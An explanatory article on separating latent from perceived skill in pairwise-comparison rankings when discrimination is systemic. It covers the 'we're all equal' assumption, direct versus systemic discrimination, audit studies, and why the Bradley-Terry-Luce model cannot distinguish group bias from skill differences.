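# Separating latent skill from perceived skill when discrimination is systemic: the "we're all equal" assumption

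## Latent skill, perceived skill and discrimination without ill intent

Employers, universities and online platforms often rank people by comparing them two at a time. The judges who make the comparisons can be honest and careful and still place members of some groups too low, because the rules and customs they work under favour other groups. Correcting such a ranking requires separating people's actual skill from the skill judges perceive in them, but nobody can observe either one directly. One approach is to assume that the groups are equally skilled and attribute every difference between their rankings to the judging. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning call this assumption "we're all equal".

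Suppose two candidates for a managerial post would do the job equally well, but one comes from a poor family and lacks the habitus that the panel expects. Habitus, a term popularised by the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, means the ways of speaking, dressing and carrying oneself that people pick up from their upbringing. The panel prefers the other candidate. *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2026) gives a less detailed version of this example. The panel can make this choice even if nobody on it dislikes poor people or knows which candidate grew up poor.

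### Comparative judgement

A comparative judgement is a judgement of which of two people or items is better, older, stronger and so on. Many such judgements can be combined into a ranking of them all, which also orders pairs that no judge compared.

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the theory behind the method in 1927. Most people find it hard to rate an offence's seriousness from one to a hundred, but much easier to say which of two offences is worse. Thurstone supposed that a judge's impression of an item varies a little from one occasion to the next, so judges will sometimes put two close items in the wrong order. How often judges disagree therefore indicates how far apart the items are. A 51 to 49 split means the items are almost level, while 95 to 5 means they are far apart. In 1929 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked on the same problem for tournaments,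 estimating players' strength from games that anyone can lose by chance.

Psychologists and social scientists have used comparisons of this kind ever since, and hiring platforms now use them too. Ahnert and colleagues imagine a platform that shows outside experts two CVs at a time, asks which is stronger for the post, and sells companies the resulting ranking. The companies are mostly satisfied, but certain demographic groups keep ranking near the bottom. The cause could lie in the experts' judgments, in the choice of which candidates to compare, or in the procedure that turns judgments into ranks. A university scholarship committee that compares applicants in pairs faces the same three possibilities. The newest large use is in AI, where developers ask which of two answers from a language model is better and use the judgments to train models and to score their output.

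The method is appealing partly because comparisons seem less prone to inconsistency than marks on a rating scale. One likely reason is that a strict judge is strict with both people in the pair, so the strictness cancels out. But strictness towards one group cancels out only when both people belong to that group, and it remains in every comparison between a member and a non-member.

### Skill, as it is and as it looks

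Latent skill is a person's actual skill at the task. Perceived skill is the skill that judges act on. Bias is perceived skill minus latent skill.

Ahnert and colleagues illustrate this with six people in two groups. Two of the six have a latent skill of 51. One belongs to the privileged group and has a bias of zero, so their perceived skill is 51. The other belongs to the unprivileged group and has a bias of −9, so their perceived skill is 42. A judge who compares them will usually pick the first, although their latent skill is equal.

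The other two members of the unprivileged group have biases of −3 and +1, so one of them looks slightly more skilled than they are. On average, the three appear about 3.7 points less skilled than they are. This average is the group-wide bias, which all members share, and the rest of the bias varies from person to person. Adding 3.7 points to every member's score would therefore correct the group's average but not the individual scores. It would raise the 42 to about 46, still well short of 51, and raise the overrated member from 37 to about 41, when their latent skill is only 36.

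A more basic difficulty is that the panel's verdicts would look the same whether a candidate with a perceived skill of 42 has a latent skill of 51 and a bias of −9, or a latent skill of 42 and no bias.

### Discrimination without a prejudiced judge

A bias of −9 might arise even if no judge means harm. Ahnert and colleagues attribute it to systemic discrimination, a term they take from *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021), by Mehrabi, Morstatter, Saxena and colleagues. The survey applies the term to policies, customs or behaviours that are part of an organisation's culture or structure and that may perpetuate discrimination against some groups. In one of its examples, a restaurant honours customers' requests about staff and so places its employees in a discriminatory way. In another, which is close to the managerial case, employers strongly prefer competent candidates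 who resemble them culturally and share their experiences and hobbies. If most of the people who hire come from one group, competent candidates from other groups lose out.

The survey's definition does not mention intent. Ahnert and colleagues add that the policies and customs count even when people carry them out with no ill intent, and this has good precedent. In a 1987 case brought by Action Travail des Femmes, a women's employment group, the Supreme Court of Canada described systemic discrimination at work as the result of the ordinary ways employers recruit, hire and promote staff, "none of which is necessarily designed to promote discrimination" (quoted in *Evidence in Cases of Systemic Discrimination*, from the Canadian public-service union PSAC). In *Sociological Perspectives on Racial Discrimination*, the sociologists Small and Pager (2020) go further, arguing that where institutions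 discriminate, it may not matter whether anyone now making decisions chooses to discriminate, because the institution carries past discrimination forward.

Economists have usually studied direct discrimination, a narrower concept that means treating two people differently because of their group when the evidence about them is the same. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) contrasts direct and systemic discrimination using *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a landmark US civil rights case. The company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. White and Black employees with the same schooling had the same right to transfer, so the rule did not directly discriminate. But fewer Black employees had diplomas, partly because of discrimination in secondary education, and the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the work. Among employees equally able to do the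 job, Black employees were therefore less likely to qualify for a transfer. The paper defines total discrimination as the whole disparity between groups among equally qualified people, and systemic discrimination as what remains after subtracting the direct part.

Whether discrimination is direct or systemic does not depend on whether it is intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* explains why, using the related idea of indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral falls harder on one group. A judge with an implicit bias may sincerely disown it and still mark people down because they are women, which is direct discrimination without intent. An employer who wants to get rid of women may announce a policy of firing everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches, which is indirect discrimination even though it is deliberate. On one leading account, the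 difference is whether the trait leads to the disadvantage because somebody, consciously or not, thinks of the person as having that trait.

The managerial panel could go wrong in any of three ways. A member who looks down on poor families discriminates directly and knowingly. A member who sees a postcode on the CV and rates the candidate lower without noticing discriminates directly and unknowingly. Or the panel may respond only to a candidate's manner, and would mark down a banker's son just as much for the same manner. It then treats equal evidence equally, and the harm comes from the custom of taking manner as evidence of skill when manner depends partly on upbringing. Removing names and addresses from the file might help in the first two cases, but not in the third.

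Bohren and colleagues tested how much such a mechanism matters when judges are on their guard. They asked real hiring managers to rate made-up résumés for entry-level jobs. An earlier field study by Pager had found that Black applicants got through the early stages of hiring less often than equally qualified white applicants. Some résumés had distinctively white names and the amount of work experience that white applicants' success rate would produce. Others had distinctively Black names and either the same experience or the smaller amount that Black applicants' lower success rate would produce. When experience was equal, the names made only a small and statistically insignificant difference. Résumés with Black names and less experience scored about a fifth of a standard deviation below those with white names, even though the managers knew about Pager's findings and how the gap in experience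 had arisen.

Managers who have just read about a discrimination study may well be careful about names, so the small effect of names is weak evidence about ordinary hiring. The effect of experience is harder to dismiss, because it appeared despite the same warning. The 2025 version of the paper by Bohren, Hull and Imas reports a field experiment that found a similar process in recommendation letters, where differences in the language used for women and men can lead to discrimination in science and engineering hiring. A reader who takes the letters at face value can discriminate in this way without holding anything against women.

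A laboratory experiment in the 2022 paper comes closer to treating perceived skill as latent skill plus a bias. The researchers randomly assigned workers to two groups, so that neither had a built-in advantage in skill, and had them complete a series of tasks. Recommenders estimated each worker's output from a noisy signal that ran too high for one group and too low for the other. Evaluators saw only the recommenders' estimates. In one version of the experiment, recommenders and evaluators knew how the signal was skewed, could see which group each worker belonged to, and earned more for accurate estimates. The recommenders still corrected only part of the skew, and the evaluators made no statistically significant correction for the rest. Telling judges about a bias and paying them to allow for it may therefore not be enough, which is a reason to consider correcting the scores afterwards.

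### Two assumptions about the gap

In that laboratory, the researchers knew that the groups were equally skilled because they were formed at random. Outside it, people have to make assumptions about how skill is distributed. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016, revised 2021) names the two assumptions that most work on the subject relies on, often without stating them. Both concern the construct, the quality a decision ought to rest on, as opposed to the evidence that stands in for it. For a college, the construct might be an applicant's ability to succeed, and the evidence might be school grades and test scores.

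"We're all equal" is the assumption that the construct has almost the same distribution in every group. Individuals can still differ in ability, but each group has strong and weak members in about the same proportions. Under this assumption, evidence that shows one group behind is faulty. Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading, in which the groups may really differ but the decision should treat them as if they did not, because the causes lie outside people's control. The mathematics is the same for both readings, but the justifications they need are quite different.

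"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the evidence accurately reflects latent skill for every group. A college that holds this assumption will read a gap in test scores as a gap in ability to succeed. The college can still accept that tests are a little noisy, as long as the errors don't systematically disadvantage one group.

The two assumptions conflict only when groups differ in average perceived skill. Suppose one group's average is 9 points below another's. Under "what you see is what you get", all 9 points are a difference in skill, while under "we're all equal", all 9 are bias. Both assumptions can be wrong, since 4 points might be skill and 5 bias. Friedler and colleagues allow for this when they note that biased measurement can widen an existing difference. They suggest that people fall back on "we're all equal" in practice because nobody can observe the construct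 and find the true split. Ahnert and colleagues adopt it for their ranking experiment, where they set the groups' skill themselves.

The choice between the assumptions affects what counts as a fair result. Group fairness compares statistics across groups, such as the share of each group that gets an offer or the rate of mistaken rejections. Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people, so it depends on how similarity is judged. The two people with a latent skill of 51 are alike by that measure and should rank together, but a panel that goes by perceived skill sees a 51 and a 42 and has no reason to think it is treating similar people differently.

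Anyone who corrects a ranking, or checks someone else's correction, therefore needs to decide first what counts as skill. If an easy manner with clients is part of managing well, then some of what looked like bias against the poorer candidate is a real difference in skill, though perhaps one with an unjust history. The next steps are to find where disadvantage enters, and then to model the comparisons and see how much can be learned from them. It makes sense to ask whether equal skill is a reasonable assumption, and which fairness test fits the answer, only after these steps. The test cannot settle the moral question of whether groups are owed equal outcomes, which also has to be answered before anyone changes the ranking.

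## Deciding what counts as skill and finding where disadvantage enters

A college that wants determined students cannot measure determination directly, so it gives applicants a questionnaire and adds up the answers. Friedler and colleagues use this case to separate three things that are easy to confuse. The construct space holds the qualities the college would ideally judge by, such as determination, or "grit". The observed space holds what the college can measure, such as the questionnaire score. The decision space holds the outcomes, such as a yes or no, or a predicted level of performance to which the college then applies a threshold. For an employer, the construct might be how well an applicant knows the work, and the observation might be how many years they have spent in a similar job.

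People's positions relative to one another can change from one space to the next. Some of this is ordinary noise, which affects everyone alike. Friedler and colleagues call it structural bias when the step from construct to observation distorts distances between groups more than distances within them. They define group skew as the distortion between groups divided by the average distortion within them. As an example, they cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college entrance test, worked differently for African-American students, so a gap in scores need not reflect a gap in ability. When the skew arises between observation and decision, they call it direct discrimination, which is close to how economists use the term.

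Nobody can calculate the skew between construct and observation, because the construct can't be observed. The definition is still useful because it treats bias as a mismatch between the two, so anyone who uses it has to say what the construct is.

### The choice of construct

Friedler and colleagues describe three philosophies of college admission. A college might admit the students who have achieved the most by the time they apply. It might look for innate potential, regardless of how upbringing has affected it, in which case the construct is intelligence and diligence at birth. Or it might use admissions as a social equaliser, admitting applicants from different classes at about the same rate. The construct is then what each applicant would be like if all applicants had come from equal class backgrounds.

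Suppose that applicants from poor families score 100 points lower on an entrance test, and that the college knows exactly why, which no college could in practice. They lose 30 points on questions that presume a middle-class childhood, and the other 70 because they went to worse schools and learned less. A college that rewards achievement should treat the 30 points as bias and the 70 as a difference in skill. A college that looks for potential should treat all 100 as bias, provided that the groups were equal at birth. The social equaliser, which has decided that class should not count, also sets aside all 100, whether or not the groups were equal at birth.

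So the same scores contain either 30 or 100 points of bias, depending on what the college wants to reward. Friedler and colleagues connect this choice to the economist John Roemer's question of when in a person's life society should level the playing field and, from then on, hold people responsible for their own efforts.

Employers can abuse this freedom by picking whichever construct makes an embarrassing gap disappear or a welcome one look earned. Writing down the construct before seeing the results gives some protection. The purpose of the decision also narrows the choice. Potential at birth, for example, makes sense for a university that has four years to teach people, but very little sense for a hospital that needs a surgeon next week.

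### Potential, ability and evidence

The 70 points and the 30 points arose at different stages, which *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) names separately. The paper places a potential space before the construct space, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between native endowments and trained abilities. Potential is what a person starts with, and the paper sets the start at conception because a mother's circumstances already affect a child in the womb. The construct space holds only realised abilities, meaning how good a candidate is at the time of hiring. Life's bias is the inequality that enters as potential develops into ability, through influences such as schools, family income and connections. Measurement bias enters when somebody tries to measure that ability.

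"We're all equal" can mean that groups have the same potential or that they have the same abilities now. A person can believe both claims, only one, or neither. In Hertweck and colleagues' example, every group is born with the same capacity to become good salespeople, but members of one group have less money and take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships. By the time they apply for sales jobs, their CVs show less skill because they have less skill. Calling this difference "life's bias" does not settle whether it is unjust, which Hertweck and colleagues discuss separately.

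The two biases call for different remedies. A better test would recover the 30 points, but even a perfect test would still show the other 70, which only teaching or a deliberate allowance could make up. If students from poor families do better at college than their scores predicted, that is a sign of measurement bias. Life's bias gives no such sign, because the lower scores correctly predict lower marks. Even this check can mislead. Binns (2020) points out in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that students may meet racism or sexism at the college itself, which would lower the results the college uses to check its test.

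In the earlier example, a panel choosing a manager marks down a candidate from a poor family for lacking the expected manner. If the job is to plan shifts and settle disputes, and people with a rougher manner do it equally well, then manner is a faulty sign of skill and the lower mark is measurement bias. If the manager has to win over wealthy clients, and an easy manner with them brings in business, then manner is part of the skill the job requires, and the candidate has less of that skill because of life's bias.

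The smoother manager's manner is harder to classify if clients trust it only because they share the panel's tastes, since it then brings in revenue without improving the work. A firm that defines skill as revenue will count the manner as skill and build its clients' prejudice into the definition, much like the restaurant that assigns staff according to customers' wishes. If the firm instead defines skill as the quality of the work, it will treat credit for the manner as bias. Measurement can't settle which definition to use, because firms that disagree about it may agree on all the facts.

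A panel can still make some progress by asking how long a candidate would lack the expected manner. If a new manager can pick it up in three months, lacking it is a poor reason to refuse someone a post they might hold for ten years. The panel can also write down what the manner is supposed to achieve, then check whether past managers without it achieved less. But if superiors who like the manner wrote the appraisals used in that comparison, the manner will look like skill whether or not it is.

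Binns offers a second case for testing the distinction, an imagined bank whose records show that men have repaid their loans more often than women. He drew on a public set of German credit data, in which women's and men's shares of favourable labels differ by 11%. The bank finds several likely reasons for the gap in repayment, including that its clerks have been more lenient with men about deadlines and that women are more often single parents, whose expenses are hard to predict.

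Hertweck and colleagues interpret the clerks' leniency as measurement bias and single parenthood as life's bias. If a man and a woman both pay two weeks late and the clerk extends only the man's deadline, their records differ although their conduct was the same. But a single mother whose childcare bill doubles one month may really miss a payment. Binns does not separate the two biases. The bank in his example concludes that both reflect unjust social structures and adjusts for both.

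Allowing for the clerks' leniency should improve the bank's forecasts, because it removes an error. Allowing for single parenthood means lending to some people who are more likely to miss payments, and somebody has to bear the cost, possibly the borrower herself if she defaults. That may still be the right policy, but the bank has to justify it on grounds of justice, since the records were accurate. If the bank's ledgers show when payments arrived, it can check whether clerks labelled men and women differently for the same delay, but it can't learn from them how reliably the single mother would have paid if she had had help with the children.

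One bias can also turn into the other. If the clerk wrongly marks a woman as a late payer, she may have to pay more interest on her next loan. The higher interest makes that loan harder to repay, so the error in her record reduces her actual ability to repay.

### Who is compared, and by what criteria

Unlike the manager and the borrower, some people are never judged at all. Ahnert and colleagues simulate several ways of choosing whom to compare and name three biases that affect who takes part. With representation bias, the people compared do not reflect the population, as when few women appear in comparisons of job performance in a male-dominated field. With popularity bias, those who already rank high attract more comparisons, as search results at the top of a page do. With self-selection bias, people decide whether to compete, and students whose parents did not go to college may never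 apply for a scholarship because they think themselves unworthy of it.

Correcting scores afterwards does not help students who did not apply. Self-selection also complicates the assumption of equal skill. If only the most confident first-generation students apply, they may well be stronger on average than the other applicants, even if the two groups are equally skilled in the population at large. They could also be weaker. Anyone who assumes that the groups are equal has to say whether they mean everyone, everyone eligible, or everyone who applied.

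Disadvantage can also enter through the criteria. Duke Power's diploma rule kept out Black employees who could do the work. Bohren and colleagues cite other cases. In one, employers screened applicants by a height-to-weight ratio calibrated on people of Anglo-Celtic descent. In another, subjective hiring tests designed for men put women at a disadvantage until employers changed the tests or brought in more objective ones.

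A criterion can also disadvantage a group without scoring its members too low on average. If a test designed for men measures women less precisely, the strongest women will not stand out from the good ones, and an employer who wants only the very best will mostly pick men. Bohren and colleagues call this differential screening. An evaluator who knows that a test scores one group ten points too low can add ten points, but adding points doesn't make a test more precise. To correct for the imprecision, the employer has to gather better information about the women or ignore some of what it knows about the men.

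An experiment with fictitious job applicants provides recent evidence that criteria matter. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) analyses 36,880 applications sent to 9,220 advertisements in 2016 and 2017, all in the names of new college graduates. The researchers assigned names and qualifications at random, so any difference in callbacks within one advertisement was due to the name. In management jobs, Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men received 18 to 28% fewer callbacks than white men. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below white men's in management and 1.7 points below in office and administrative work. In management, a Black man had to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a white man got from five.

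Braun and colleagues think the difference arises because employers can screen office workers with tests and certificates but have to rely on judgement to assess managers. To test this, they gave some applicants an internship in sales and client work, or a combination of programming and data analysis skills. In jobs that allow little discretion, these credentials narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 and 3.7 points, enough on these estimates to close it. They did not narrow the gap in jobs that allow a lot of discretion.

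The effect of the credentials is well established, because the researchers assigned them at random. They could not assign discretion at random, so something else about management jobs might explain why the credentials failed there. An objective criterion can also be unfair. A high school diploma is very easy to verify, but Duke Power used it to turn down people who could do the job.

### Credentials that earlier decisions produced

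The researchers assigned the internship in that experiment, but a real applicant gets one from an employer, who may have discriminated when choosing interns. Bohren and colleagues developed their theory for cases like this, where one decision becomes evidence for the next.

They introduce it with an invented example about cancer screening. A nurse takes each patient's history and writes it up, and a physician reads the file and decides whether to recommend a test. Three economists study whether the recommendations discriminate by race. The first gives Black and white patients identical files and finds that the physician recommends the test slightly less often to white patients. The second has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds that white patients get the recommendation slightly more often, because the nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious language. The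 third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds that white patients get the recommendation much more often. This is because Black patients know less about cancer in their families, since their parents and grandparents saw fewer doctors.

The three disagree because each defines "equally qualified for the test" differently, and none of them is mistaken. This is the same problem as choosing a construct. Bohren and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state at the outset which decisions they are including and what qualification people bring to the first one. Total discrimination is the average difference in how the final decision-maker treats members of two groups who started with the same qualification. The systemic part is the gap that would remain if that decision-maker applied one group's rule to both groups.

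A small calculation shows how this works. Take workers who all have the same level of skill. In group A, 60% of them get a good reference, and in group B, 40%. A hiring manager who does not know which group anyone belongs to hires 70% of those with a good reference and 30% of the rest. (References are worth reading because, across all levels of skill, better workers tend to get better ones.) The hiring rates are:

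- Group A: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%
- Group B: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

The manager treats workers with equal references equally, so there is no direct discrimination at this stage. Total discrimination is 8 percentage points, all of it systemic. This is the 20-point gap in good references multiplied by the 40 points that a good reference adds to a worker's chances. The 8-point gap would disappear if the referees became fair or the manager stopped relying on references.

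A manager who knew about the referees could also close it by hiring 78% of group B's workers with good references and 38% of those without, or 54% overall. But the manager would then treat two people with the same reference differently because of their group. Bohren and colleagues call this "reverse" direct discrimination, and the physician in their example does a little of it, apparently because she partly distrusts the nurses' notes. A manager who relies on skewed references can't treat people with the same reference equally and also treat people with the same skill equally.

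If the manager also discriminates, hiring only 60% of group B's workers with good references, group B's hiring rate falls to 42% and total discrimination rises to 12 points. The direct portion depends on which group's references are used in the calculation. With group A's references, the extra 10-point penalty affects 60% of people, so 6 points are direct and 6 are systemic. With group B's, it affects 40%, so 4 points are direct and 8 are systemic. Bohren and colleagues allow either calculation, or the average of the two, so a claim that half of a gap is systemic can depend on which one was used.

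Systemic discrimination can affect the evidence of a person's skill, as it does here, or the skill itself. Bohren and colleagues call these the informational and technological sources. They correspond only roughly to measurement bias and life's bias, because life's bias includes any inequality in how people develop, whereas systemic discrimination includes only the effects of discrimination in other decisions.

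An experiment in an earlier version of their paper illustrates the technological source. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and let them choose how hard to work for two companies, which paid them according to a noisy signal of their effort. The first company paid members of one group less for the same effort, while the second paid everybody by the same rule. Participants who expected the lower pay worked less, so the second company paid their group less as well. Random assignment had made the groups equal at the start, but "we're all equal" was no longer true of their output by the time the second company paid them.

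### Two field experiments

To measure systemic discrimination outside the laboratory, Bohren and colleagues follow real or simulated applicants through more than one decision, a method they call an iterated audit. In their first study, on work experience, they sent made-up résumés with distinctively white or Black names to firms in the car industry, where an earlier study had found the largest racial gap in callbacks. Among applicants with no experience, 25.6% of those with white names and 13.2% of those with Black names got a callback. With one earlier job on the résumé, the figures were 31% and 27%, a direct gap of only 4 points. But applicants need a first job to get experience, and the gap among those looking for one was 12.4 points.

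How much this matters depends on the number of jobs available. Hiring managers in the industry told the researchers that about 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants end in an offer. Multiplying this by the callback rates gives a white applicant about a 14% chance of a job from each application and a Black applicant about 7%. If the outcomes of applications were independent, about 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants would have a job after eight applications, the median number of local openings. After fifty, nearly everyone in both groups would have one. The gap in experience is therefore largest when the number of jobs is moderate, and small when there are very few or very many. At the median number of openings, Bohren and colleagues estimate that total discrimination in the second round of hiring was nearly double direct discrimination.

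That figure is not a reliable estimate for hiring in general, because the study used an industry known for a large gap, calculated the systemic part instead of tracking real careers, and relied on managers' own reports for the rate of offers. It also estimated that experience shrinks the gap by about 8 points, but with a standard error of more than 4. The mechanism is easier to accept than its exact size, since it requires only a racial gap in first jobs and a benefit from having had a first job, and the experiment found both.

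The second study looked at recommendation letters for jobs in science and engineering. Real letters describe different people with different records, so the researchers had a language model write letters from résumés that were identical except for the name. The letters differed in the same ways that earlier studies had found in letters written by people. In one, Matthew "independently spearheaded projects", while in another Emily "reliably developed and maintained software applications".

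The researchers then showed résumés and letters to 296 hiring managers. Each manager rated four candidates on their chance of reaching the next stage and gave a likely hourly wage. The managers had a reason to rate carefully, because the researchers would use the ratings to match the managers with real applicants. Some saw a man with a letter written for a man, some saw a woman with that same letter under her name, and some saw a woman with a letter written for a woman.

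| Comparison | What it measures | Chance of hiring | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a man's letter, woman with a woman's letter | Total | 28.6% of a standard deviation | 31.4% |
| Man and woman with the same letter | Direct | Small, not significant | Small, not significant; leans towards the woman |
| Woman with a man's letter, woman with a woman's letter | Systemic | 26.6% | 42.7% |

Almost all of the disadvantage came from the letters, but it is unclear which words caused it. Scores for language about ability, leadership and similar qualities explained very little of the difference in ratings. A firm that told its referees to avoid a list of gendered words might therefore do little to reduce the disadvantage.

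An obvious objection is that a language model wrote the letters. Evidence from real letters, however, supports the first link in the chain, from the candidate's sex to the wording of the letter. In *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025) studied a large sample of letters from the academic job market for economists and found that women receive fewer letters that stress ability and more that stress hard work. They also ran two experiments on recommendation and recruitment, one with academic economists and one with a broader college-educated group, which confirmed that recommendations are gendered. For the second link, from the wording to the manager's rating, the figures in the table still depend on the model's letters.

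### Why identical CVs miss the systemic part

Researchers usually test employers for discrimination with an audit, in which they send out applications that are identical except for a name that suggests race or sex. If they audited the manager who hires 70% of workers with good references and 30% of workers without them, the manager would pick the same share of both groups whenever their references matched. The researchers would correctly conclude that the manager does not discriminate directly. But the audit would miss the 8-point gap between equally skilled workers, because that gap comes from the difference in references, which the researchers removed by design.

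The audit by Braun and colleagues has the same limit, which they acknowledge: they measure the first callback and leave the later sequence to work like that of Bohren and colleagues. Their fictitious applicants were equally likely to have had the internship in sales, whatever their names. If real employers favour white men for such internships, a white man benefits from both the internship and his name, but the audit measures only the effect of the name. Braun and colleagues also looked at real graduates in mid-career, and found Black men 9.5 percentage points less likely than white men to hold the high-discretion jobs where callback gaps were largest. The difference was still 7.7 points among people who had studied the same subjects as the fictitious applicants. This difference reflects workers' own choices as well as decades of decisions by schools and employers, and the audit cannot show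 how much each contributed.

This limit matters most when an audit finds no discrimination. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 American audits of sex discrimination in hiring from 1990 to 2022, with 243,202 fictitious applications in total. It found no statistically significant discrimination overall, though the results varied by type of occupation. Audits like these can't detect disadvantage in references, internships and first jobs, because their designers made those equal. In the experiment with letters, managers treated men and women alike when the letters were the same and quite differently when they were not. A null result therefore neither shows that men and women now compete on equal terms nor suggests that some hidden disadvantage must exist.

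To measure total discrimination, researchers have to compare people who are equally skilled, whether or not they look equal on paper. One economist could make this kind of comparison for cancer screening because patients can be tested for cancer. A firm ranking candidates for a managerial post has no such test for skill, and often has only its panel's judgments of who looked better.

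## Modelling the comparisons and seeing what they cannot reveal

With enough comparisons from its panel, a firm can estimate each candidate's perceived skill and the average gap between two groups, but it can't determine from the comparisons alone how much of that gap is bias. The usual statistical model of comparisons makes this limit easy to prove and shows exactly what an assumption of equal skill adds.

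### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

The model gives each person a single number s, their perceived skill, and turns the difference between two people's numbers into a chance of winning:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two people with the same s each win half the time. If i leads by 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about one third, so i wins 75% of the time, or odds of three to one. Each further 1.1 triples the odds, so a lead of 2.2 gives nine to one, or 90%. A unit of s is much larger than a point in the earlier example of six people. Someone with a lead of 9 in s would lose only about one comparison in 8,000.

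*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Zermelo's work on tournaments and to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. It is also called the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, after the psychologist Duncan Luce. In 1959 he proposed that the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not depend on which other options are available, which implies the same formula.

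Nobody observes s directly, so analysts choose the scores that would have made the recorded results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If one candidate beats another in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate is a lead of 1.1. The model can also estimate the gap between people who were never compared directly. If Ann leads Ben by 1.1 and Ben leads Carl by 1.1, Ann should beat Carl 90% of the time. This works only if a chain of comparisons links everyone. A firm that compared men only with men and women only with women could rank the people within each group but could not compare the two groups. Even with a complete chain, the results depend only on differences between scores, so analysts must pick a zero point, for example by making all the scores add up to zero.

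The model uses only 99 free numbers to describe the chances of winning in all 4,950 pairs that a hundred people can form. It can't represent a cycle in which Ann usually beats Ben, Ben usually beats Carl and Carl usually beats Ann, as could happen if the panel noticed a different quality in each pairing. Comparing the model's predictions with the results can reveal such a cycle, but not a bias that affects a whole group equally. If the panel sees every member of a group as 1.1 points less skilled than they are, the scores are still consistent with one another, so a good fit is not evidence of fair judging.

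### Why comparisons cannot separate skill from bias

Let t be a person's latent skill and b the group-wide bias against the disadvantaged group. Perceived skill s is t for the advantaged group and t + b for the disadvantaged group. Setting the advantaged group's bias to zero loses no generality, because only the difference in bias between the groups affects who wins a comparison.

Suppose b is −1.1 and two people from different groups have the same latent skill. The disadvantaged person then wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1.1)), or about 25%. Ahnert and colleagues simulated a similar amount of bias, with members of the privileged group winning an average of 75% of comparisons with members of the other group.

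Now take any number c. Add c to the latent skill of everyone in the disadvantaged group, and subtract c from b. Each member's perceived skill becomes

(t + c) + (b − c) = t + b

which is what it was before. No score s has changed, so no chance of winning has changed, either within a group or between groups. Any set of verdicts the panel could return is therefore exactly as probable under the new values as under the old. Evidence can favour one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation, and here it never is. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimates of s more precise but does nothing to divide s into t and b.

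Suppose the firm finds a mean perceived skill of 0.4 in the advantaged group and −0.7 in the disadvantaged group. All of these explanations fit its data equally well:

| Explanation | Mean latent skill, advantaged | Mean latent skill, disadvantaged | Bias b | Mean perceived skill, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is all skill | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| The gap is part skill, part bias | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
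| The gap is all bias | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| The disadvantaged group is more skilled | 0.4 | 0.9 | −1.6 | −0.7 |

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for language models that judge other models' answers. These judges often prefer elaborate answers to terse ones of equal quality, so elaboration corresponds to group membership. To check the proof on real verdicts, the researchers set the bias to each of a range of values, re-estimated quality each time, and measured how well the model fit the verdicts. In all 48 sets of verdicts, the fit was equally good at every value, and it remained so when the number of comparisons grew 26-fold.

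Xu and colleagues don't claim this is new, since statisticians and psychometricians have long known closely related results. They complain that people who correct AI judges often report the estimated bias as if they had measured it.

### What "we're all equal" adds

"We're all equal" picks one row of the table. If the two groups have the same mean latent skill, the difference between their mean perceived scores has to be the bias:

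b = −0.7 − 0.4 = −1.1

The correction adds 1.1 to the score of everyone in the disadvantaged group. If a member of that group has a perceived skill of 0.2 and a rival from the other group has 0.9, the panel would choose the disadvantaged person about 33% of the time. The correction raises that person's score to 1.3, which gives them a 60% chance of winning before a panel without the group-wide bias. The real panel would still choose the rival about two times out of three.

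The arithmetic requires only equal means, while the assumption concerns the whole distribution of skill in large populations. In small groups, the means can differ by chance even if the assumption is true. If skill has a standard deviation of 1 in both populations and ten people from each apply, their mean latent skills will typically differ by around 0.4 or 0.5, and the correction will treat that difference as bias. With 200 people in each group, as in the simulations by Ahnert and colleagues, the difference will typically be around 0.1.

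Their six-person example shows how large the error can get. The three privileged people have latent skills of 79, 51 and 3, which average 44.3. The three unprivileged people average 33.3 in latent skill and 29.7 in perceived skill. Closing the gap in perceived skill would take 14.7 points, although the average bias is only 3.7. The unprivileged person whom judges see as a 42 would rise to nearly 57, well above the equally skilled privileged person at 51. This correction needs far more than six people, but many shortlists have six or fewer.

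An analyst can also adopt the assumption without noticing. Statistical software will return a single value for b if the analyst supplies a prior, which is a starting assumption about which values are likely. A common choice is to treat everyone's latent skill as a draw from one distribution, whatever their group, and to treat the bias as probably not far from zero. Xu and colleagues derive the estimate that results. Applied to 70 advantaged and 30 disadvantaged people with the gap of 1.1, a skill distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and plenty of comparisons, their formula gives these values:

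- If the prior for the bias has a standard deviation of 3.2, the setting they use, the estimate of b is about −1.09.
- If it has a standard deviation of 0.22, the estimate is about −0.55.

The data are the same in both cases. With the wider prior, the software attributes almost the whole gap to bias because the analyst has assumed that skill is unrelated to group, which is a less visible form of "we're all equal". With the narrower prior, it attributes half the gap to skill because the analyst has also assumed that bias is probably very small. Readers who are given only the estimate can't see how much it depends on the analyst's choice of prior.

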